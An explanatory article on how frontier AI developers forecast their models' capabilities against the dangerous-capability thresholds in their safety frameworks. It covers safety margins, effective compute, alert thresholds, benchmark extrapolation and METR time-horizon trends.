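# How AI companies forecast their models' capabilities to judge how close they are to safety thresholds

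## Capability thresholds and why companies forecast them

Companies that build the most advanced AI models try to estimate when those models will be able to do certain dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. They do so because they have promised to protect such models more strictly than ordinary ones, and stricter protection takes time to build. They make these promises in safety frameworks, published policies that link levels of dangerous ability to security and deployment measures, called safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company says it needs stricter safeguards.

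METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, nine of which had set capability thresholds. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish one and to describe how they define and assess their thresholds.

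### A biological and a cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to maintain AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and access controls that exempt trusted users from the screening. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who stole them could run the model without any of the company's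 restrictions.

The cyber example comes from OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must then have strong security controls around the model, safeguards against misuse before offering it to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. A Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for that level in April 2025, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

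Frameworks differ in which capabilities they cover. Anthropic's July 2026 table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. In March 2025, the company listed cyber operations only as a capability it would keep assessing, saying that the right threshold was not yet clear.

Both examples describe what somebody could accomplish with a model, which no single test measures directly. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative" scores chosen in advance, and a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results together with other evidence. For the same reason, someone can forecast next year's test scores well and still misjudge whether a novice with the model could make a weapon.

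### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Safeguards take time to put in place. OpenAI (2023) gave this as its reason for forecasting in the first version of its framework, saying that many of the measures for higher risk levels, including hardened security, "require adequate lead time to implement". In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. The standard also covered control of the software supply chain, continuous monitoring and independent audits. Under the same policy, Anthropic would ideally take about a month to test a notably stronger model and decide what the results meant. A company probably could not move even 5% of its employees into security work in the weeks between a worrying test and a planned launch.

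Tests can give a company very little warning that a model may have reached a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests of an upcoming model, Astra, "over the past few days" had shown significant advances. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from these tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, meaning it could not show with enough confidence that Astra was below that threshold. If those tests had been the company's only source of warning, it would have had only days to prepare.

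Companies also test at intervals, and models improve in between. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a single measure that combines better algorithms and more training computation. Anthropic also ran one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. That interval was originally three months, but Anthropic lengthened it in October 2024 after finding that the shorter cycle led its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. The change seems a reasonable trade-off, but it leaves more progress unmeasured between tests, which the company has to estimate.

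A model can improve after its training has ended, as people find better ways to draw out its abilities. This work, called elicitation, uses better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps). Testers do some elicitation themselves, but users keep experimenting for as long as they have the model and may find methods nobody had thought of during testing. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do.

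Anthropic included the same concern in its 2025 standard of proof. To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The standard included a margin because a customer might strengthen the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or a thief might steal the model in the months after the test and strengthen it. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that these future effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

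### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company tests a model in January and finds that it falls short of the biological threshold. The company may then want to predict whether that model would cross the threshold with more elicitation, whether its next model will cross it, or when one of its models will first cross it. People often call any of these predictions a "forecast", although they require different evidence.

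The question about the January model concerns one set of weights, which no further large training run will change, so the answer depends on how much prompts, tools and fine-tuning will improve and who will have access to them. Data on how much past models gained from such methods after release would be useful evidence. The forecast helps the company judge whether it can safely release the model under its existing safeguards.

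To forecast the next model's capabilities, the company has to predict the effect of training that it has not finished and perhaps not begun, with more computation, better algorithms and different data. If it expects that model to cross a threshold, it can start building safeguards before the model exists, and it can also slow down. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves such decisions with the chief executive, could limit further training when a model fell just below a threshold, so that the next model would not cross it before the safeguards were ready.

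A date depends on all of this and on the company's schedule, including when the computing hardware arrives, how long training takes, and whether the company postpones a project. A forecaster can correctly predict that the next model will cross a threshold but be wrong by half a year about when, because the company trained the model late. A forecaster can also get the year right but be wrong about which model will cross. People who have to recruit security staff or fit out a data centre need a date because this work takes months and they have to know when to start.

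Company documents do not always distinguish between forecasts of gains from better elicitation, gains from further training, and the date a model will reach a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for informal estimates of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and of how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. The second estimate also covers further training, up to a round of testing that might come after six months, or sooner if capability grew quickly. Neither estimate gives a date for reaching a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer to forecasting dates, because its stated purpose was to develop lead times for safety and security measures.

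### The written duty to forecast

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) opens by describing processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI required its Preparedness team to forecast changes in risk levels, summarise the evidence for any early warning that was due, and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board. The team also had to do sustained research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale.

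OpenAI's main written commitments applied to models that "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a given level. If the company forecast that a model would reach High risk, it had to harden its security by the time the model got there, and from then on withhold deployment until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk. A forecast of Critical risk created a similar obligation for development. The Safety Advisory Group could also propose that the company speed up its security work in response to a forecast increase in risk.

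Version 2, of April 2025, keeps much less of this. OpenAI (2026) still described that version in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its main text no longer includes a regular forecasting process, assigns no team the task, and mentions no monthly report. Forecasts can still lead to action in three ways, most clearly at Critical, the highest level, where models that OpenAI forecasts to reach it need additional safeguards during development. OpenAI may also bring a model under the framework while still developing it, if its forecasts and its analysis of possible threats justify that. And when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.

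Anthropic went in a different order. Its first policy, in 2023, set a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the threshold. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the margin with a general requirement to estimate how further training and research would change a model's test results. Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature for it to know how large the margin should be. Version 2.1 listed forecasting as the last of four parts of a full capability assessment, after a map of the ways someone could cause harm with the model, the tests themselves, and elicitation. Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed only the scope of the security standard, so the forecasting requirement lasted until the rewrite of February 2026.

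The forecasting requirement was modest while it lasted, and Anthropic adopted it before it had a method it trusted. The company called the forecasts informal and described the questions behind them as open research problems. It aimed to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet reliable enough for that purpose.

Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite, and version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, has no counterpart to the old fourth part. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. Each report must have a section headed "Looking forward" that outlines Anthropic's plans for continuing to monitor and reduce the risks. Anthropic could complete this section without predicting what any future model will be able to do. A second document, the Frontier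 Safety Roadmap, sets goals for improving safeguards and also does not address what the company's models will be able to do.

Some conditions in version 3.4 still depend on prediction. For example, the threshold for automated AI research can count as crossed partly because Anthropic expects the pace of progress to double, before it has observed a doubling. Certain commitments to delay development apply when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The policy doesn't prescribe a method for making these predictions.

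The rewrite also changed the consequences of a late forecast. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level. Under such a rule, a company that failed to see a threshold coming would have to stop until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic now commits to delay only in particular competitive situations, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. This probably weakens the pressure to forecast well, though companies have practical reasons to plan ahead even if their policies don't require it.

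### How much the public can see

Companies publish very little of their forecasting. Outsiders can read the thresholds, the rules, and test results for released models, but they can seldom see what a company expected beforehand. The threshold tables in Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework don't give a probability or date for crossing any threshold.

OpenAI designed its monthly reports of 2023 for readers inside the company. For major deployments, its 2025 framework commits it to publishing the scope of testing, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying, and any other decisive context. A forecast would appear only if it were part of those reasons or that context. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, must disclose that it has made them, and shares the complete text with at least 200 employees. The published reports give outsiders a fuller account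 of present risk than test scores alone would, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish expected dates or the probabilities it assigns to them.

European rules may lead companies to make more forecasts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is not legally binding, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital regulation. METR's (2025) template for the kind of framework the Code calls for includes a heading for calendar forecasts, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Tiers are the Code's term for levels of risk, which companies define largely by capability. Companies that make these estimates do not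 have to make them public, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, describes itself as a publicly available summary of the framework that the company maintains under the Code.

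## How far below a threshold a model must be

Companies rarely publish a date by which they expect a model to cross a threshold, but some have published testing rules that contain a forecast. A company that keeps a model under ordinary safeguards because the model tested below a threshold has to decide how far below is far enough. The size of this safety margin, or buffer, should depend on how much the company expects its models to improve before it can act on the next test.

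The margin has to cover progress between one test and the next, as well as later gains from elicitation. If the company intends to keep training while it builds safeguards, the margin also has to cover progress during that time. A company that underestimates any of these could end up with a model above the threshold and no safeguards ready, even if it ran every test on schedule.

### Measuring progress in effective compute

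Test scores are a poor unit for a margin, because ten points may be a small step on one test and a large step on another. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) instead measured the margin in effective compute, which it defined as roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without improvements in training methods.

To estimate effective compute, researchers could train several models of different sizes with one fixed method and plot each model's performance against the computation used. They would then find the point on the curve that matches the new model's performance. If the fixed method would have needed four times the previous model's computation to reach that point, effective compute has grown fourfold. The company might have used four times as much computation, or twice as much with algorithms that were twice as efficient. Anthropic's example of a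 performance measure was cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text.

By 2025, Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mixture of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. This mixture suits the purpose better than ordinary text, because a model can get better at predicting ordinary text without improving as much at biology. But the company applied the measure to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It had no metric for gains from later fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, so it tracked those in calendar months. Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and that it might replace the metric.

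### Anthropic's sixfold margin

In 2023, Anthropic worried that it might train a model past a threshold by accident. Companies train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test takes time, partly because testers probably have to fine-tune the model first. A model could therefore cross a threshold between two tests, or while testers were still working. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning sixfold below the level it was worried about.

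Suppose a model just avoids setting off the warning. By the next test, effective compute may have grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) before the real threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that it could safely continue training during the tests.

If a test gave a warning before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the threshold, training would not resume until the company defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If the warning had come too early and the model was still more than sixfold below the threshold, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to amend its policy before resuming training. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

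The sixfold margin therefore didn't have to cover the time needed to build safeguards, because a pause would cover it. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford one. Its definition of the threshold made some allowance for elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing after additional post-training work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This allowance covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. The company acknowledged that higher levels of risk might require tests at every twofold increase and a larger margin to account for how fast such techniques develop.

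Anthropic also said it would forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. It described these forecasts as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments. The margin was a stronger use of prediction, because the company had to act on a warning even if nobody had expected one.

### What Anthropic admitted in October 2024

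To establish a sixfold margin, testers need to know how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, and usually no such model exists yet. Suppose a dangerous model would score 80% on a test, and scores rise by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the warning should come at 54%. If scores instead rise by 20 points per doubling, a warning at 54% leaves a margin of only about 2.5-fold. Testers can only estimate the slope by fitting a trend to earlier results and assuming that the trend continues.

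In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that its evaluations in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It said its techniques could not confidently predict the margin, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

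Smooth improvement makes a rough estimate safer, because a moderate error in effective compute produces only a moderate error in ability. It helps less when testers underestimate what the model can already do. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which lets a model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. The company believed that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but any ability its testers missed would have made the model closer to the threshold than they thought, and they did not know how large the margin was to begin with.

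### Retesting without a fixed margin

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold interval in the new policy it adopted that month. Under version 2.1, staff ran preliminary assessments to check whether a model was due for a comprehensive one under the fourfold or six-month rule. If neither rule applied, the model needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a comprehensive assessment.

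The comprehensive assessment had no numerical standard for how far below a threshold a model must be. Staff had to write a report arguing that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded. Omitting a number was more honest than giving one the company could not verify, but it also made it harder for anyone to show that a margin was too small.

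When a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit training by shortening the fourfold step. If staff estimated that the threshold was threefold away, a fourfold step would cross it, but a twofold step would leave some room. The limit therefore had the same effect as a larger margin. Anthropic let the officer decide whether to shorten the step and by how much.

Anthropic set a stricter limit for when a model already needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it. The company would then monitor its training runs and pause any that produced a model with at least as much effective compute as that one.

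For automated AI research, Anthropic used software engineering tasks to measure the margin. It considered its two research thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour tasks on its own. It aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached this checkpoint. With the checkpoint defined in tasks, Anthropic did not have to convert programming skill into effective compute. But it did not estimate how much lead time the checkpoint would give before models reached the thresholds.

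### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When it launched its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one of these levels. It initially planned to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

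The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies more on judgement. The company sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can base these thresholds on test results, expert assessments and other information. Outsiders cannot tell whether "marginally" means a month of progress or a year.

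Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions get a lighter check, typically after a round of post-training. They need another full assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. If faster progress makes the safety margin inadequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

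When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. They then draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on security measures against theft and on deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring. If staff conclude that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, they may instead plan to move the alert threshold. An alert does not automatically stop training or prevent a release.

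Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed the company to replace a test that had given a warning too early, but it had to stop training in the meantime. Moving a warning line after a model has crossed it makes sense if the alarm was false, but the company making this decision has a commercial interest in finding that it was. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, makes the broader criticism that DeepMind's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

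Gemini 3 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of the company's main cyber benchmark, but did not solve any of the 13 challenges in a newer version from start to finish. These scores give little indication of how far the model was below the critical level, because it had solved nearly all of the older set, and a zero on the newer set doesn't show how close it was to its first success. Google DeepMind released the model and kept its existing mitigations in place.

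Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach this cyber alert, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Deep Think card to August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert in February 2026, again without reaching the critical level, according to the card summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert therefore came at least six months before any finding that a Gemini model had reached the critical level. That is useful notice, but an alert that stays on through several models doesn't help a security team decide when it must finish its work.

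Results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are harder to compare across models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in this domain. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, did not reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA. Between the two models, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to give more weight to expected harm in the real world and less to capability in isolation. Gemini 3 Pro's failure to reach the alert threshold is therefore weak evidence that it was further from being dangerous.

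Google DeepMind also uses the term "safety margin" for the allowance it makes when judging whether a model has already reached a critical level. This allowance covers uncertainty in the company's tests and threat analysis, while the alert threshold covers future progress. A company needs both, because if it leaves room for six months of progress and its test underestimates the model by three months' worth, only three months of that room remain.

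In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. These are separate thresholds with their own mitigations, and do not serve as a margin for the critical levels. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses tracked and critical levels separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

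The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first limited the model to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its cyber capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that the summary of the model's frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google could no longer demonstrate any margin between the model and those thresholds.

### How many months a margin lasts

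To find out whether safeguards will be ready in time, a company has to convert its margin into months. The following calculation is illustrative, and none of its growth rates comes from a company's forecast. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, perhaps because training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold. If a model is M-fold below a threshold and effective compute grows g-fold a year, then

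months remaining = 12 × ln(M) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies: at ninefold a year, effective compute grows by about 20% every month.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months. If users then discover elicitation methods worth as much as a doubling of effective compute, the margin halves to threefold and lasts six months. If the pace of progress also doubles, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, two years of progress fit into one. Effective compute then grows 81-fold a year (nine times nine), and the threefold margin lasts three months.

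| Assumptions | Margin left | Time left | Compared with a six-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninefold growth a year | 6-fold | 9.8 months | 3.8 months to spare |
| Ninefold growth; later elicitation worth twofold | 3-fold | 6 months | Nothing to spare |
| 81-fold growth; later elicitation worth twofold | 3-fold | 3 months | 3 months short |

In the middle case, the company finishes on time only if it starts building safeguards on the day of the test. If it first completes the assessment in a month, as Anthropic hoped to do in 2025, it finishes the safeguards a month late.

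Doubling the margin from sixfold to twelvefold adds only 3.8 months at ninefold annual growth and 1.9 months at 81-fold growth. Starting work on safeguards three months earlier adds three months at either rate, although the company may then spend money on protections it does not yet need.

The table also assumes that the company knows its margin from the start, but a model may come within range of the threshold just after a test. With six months between tests, effective compute could grow threefold before the next one. To cover that growth, another threefold growth during a six-month lead time, and a twofold gain from elicitation, the company would need an 18-fold margin (3 × 3 × 2). If the pace of progress doubled, it would need a 162-fold margin (9 × 9 × 2) on the same schedule. Anthropic's original sixfold margin was much smaller, but the company had promised to pause if its safeguards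 were late. A company without such a promise needs a larger margin or an earlier start to get the same protection.

Progress is less even than the formula implies because companies release models in steps. If a company's next model has ten times the effective compute of its last one, a single training run will use up a sixfold margin, even if the margin would last months at the average growth rate. The company would have to test during the run to notice when the margin ran out.

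## Extrapolating capabilities from test results

To convert a safety margin into months, a company needs a growth rate, which it can estimate from the test results of earlier models. Companies publish little of their own forecasting, so most public examples come from general research or from organisations that test models from several developers.

A forecaster first chooses a measure of ability, such as the share of problems a model solves on a benchmark (a standard test). They plot earlier models' results against a quantity whose future values are easier to estimate, fit a curve, and extend it to the model or date they care about. They then decide whether the projected result amounts to crossing a capability threshold.

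Forecasters can plot test results against training computation, release date or a general capability score. Computation suits a company that has already planned its next training run, but it leaves out improvements in algorithms. Using release date accounts for both, but assumes that computation keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their past pace. Forecasters can also use a general score, which combines results from many tests, to predict the result of another test, but they first have to predict the general score.

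### Exponential and S-shaped curves

Some measures have no upper limit and can keep doubling. If a measure doubles every D days and stands at H₀ today, its value after t days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

and the time it takes to reach a threshold T is

days to threshold = D × log₂(T ÷ H₀)

This is the earlier formula for safety margins in another form, with T ÷ H₀ as the margin.

Benchmark scores cannot keep doubling, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-shaped curve:

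score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here x is the computation, date or general score, and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit past results. Suppose ax + b rises by 1 each year and the best model today scores 5%. The curve then gives about 13% after one year, 28% after two, 51% after three and 74% after four. A straight line through the first two scores would give only 28% after three years. The curve is hard to fit when every model so far has scored close to zero, as is often the case at first with dangerous capabilities.

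### Why loss is easier to predict than success

Forecasters have had some of their best results with pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. As computation C grows, the loss L tends to fall along a smooth curve, L = aC^(−b) + c, where c is the loss that more computation can't remove. Loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so a slightly better model gets a slightly lower loss.

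OpenAI used this regularity to predict GPT-4's performance before training finished. According to its GPT-4 report of March 2023, the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and its prediction of the final loss was accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the others by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also described a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

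OpenAI could extrapolate a success rate only for problems that smaller models solved often enough for it to measure one. The omission of the hardest problems matters for safety thresholds because a company worried about a new dangerous capability is usually asking about tasks that its current models almost never complete.

Success on a long task can also rise abruptly while the underlying ability improves steadily. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 80% per step the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) similarly showed that many apparent jumps in ability depended on how researchers scored the test, and that a different metric could turn a jump into a smooth curve.

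A forecaster can track success on individual steps or give partial credit. But a threshold usually concerns the whole task, so the forecaster must also know how many steps the task has and whether the model can repair a failed one. Schaeffer and colleagues later identified another difficulty, which affects multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers listed, and loss does not measure that.

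Loss remains a useful measure of general progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity (the exponential of the loss) had improved over time, and proposed using this as a measure for pacing development.

### Forecasting scores on agent benchmarks

Outsiders who forecast a model's benchmark score often don't know how much computation the company used to train it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares six methods, some of which need only public information. Each method starts from either training computation or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a general capability score and convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

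They tried two general scores. One, called PC-1, is the single number that best accounts for the differences between models across many benchmarks. The other is an Elo rating, like those in chess, from a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict the next one. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

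| Method | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of eight or ten points is modest for a benchmark, but some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead. A company with a six-month lead time needs a longer forecast, and the researchers acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods. They also had few frontier models to work with.

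They then forecast results for agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran 17 models on software and cybersecurity benchmarks with one simple scaffold, and projected future scores by predicting Elo ratings from release dates and benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They made a second forecast that included the best publicly reported results. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much elicitation matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, with the simple scaffold, and 62% with the best public one.

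The researchers predicted January 2026 scores of 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they predicted 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on it. If so, the strong-elicitation forecast for Cybench was more likely to be too low, and a company would be unwise to treat the small gap as evidence that little hidden ability remained.

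The predicted dates were much less certain than one would expect from the scores. With strong elicitation, the researchers predicted that models would reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With little elicitation, the predicted date was January 2028. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, they expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, almost eight years, which is too wide for a manager to schedule a security project.

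Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress, because they had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models that improved through pretraining. OpenAI's o1 was just then introducing models that improve by spending more computation on reasoning before they answer, and a curve fitted to earlier models cannot account for this new source of progress.

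### A projection from 12 hours to 40

METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling of a percentage score. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, and a company that cares about reliable performance may prefer it.

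Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a company set an illustrative threshold of 40 hours. The horizon would have to double about 1.74 times (log₂(40 ÷ 12)) to reach it. The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes in the trend. The three doubling times used here come from METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), and the dates are counted from early February.

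| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 155 days | July 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 228 days | September 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 341 days | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by six months. Recent models are a better basis for the forecast if companies have found a lasting way to progress faster, while using the longer record gives less weight to a short burst. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, argues that the fast pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The post attributes much of that pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, companies cannot keep expanding it so quickly. But METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models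 were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The starting point is even less certain than the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At 66 hours, the model had already passed the illustrative threshold, while from 5.3 hours, reaching it would take 382 days with a doubling time of 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to estimate how long people would take on them. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five.

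The interval also extends far upward because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

These problems make the projection hard to check. In May 2026, METR cautioned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It could report only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. For a model released two months after Opus 4.6, the three trends predict horizons of roughly 15 to 19 hours, so a lower bound of 16 hours gives little evidence about which trend is right. The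 illustrative threshold of 40 hours is far above 16 hours, so METR could not have confirmed with those tasks that a model had reached it.

METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on November 20 from a suite that includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster still cannot directly compare a new result with the old 12-hour estimate, because changing the tasks also changes the estimated time horizons. When METR revised its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the tasks were the same. For a fair check, METR would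 have to run both old and new models on the longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, accounted for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, such an error would shift a threshold date by about five months, even if the forecaster had the growth rate exactly right.

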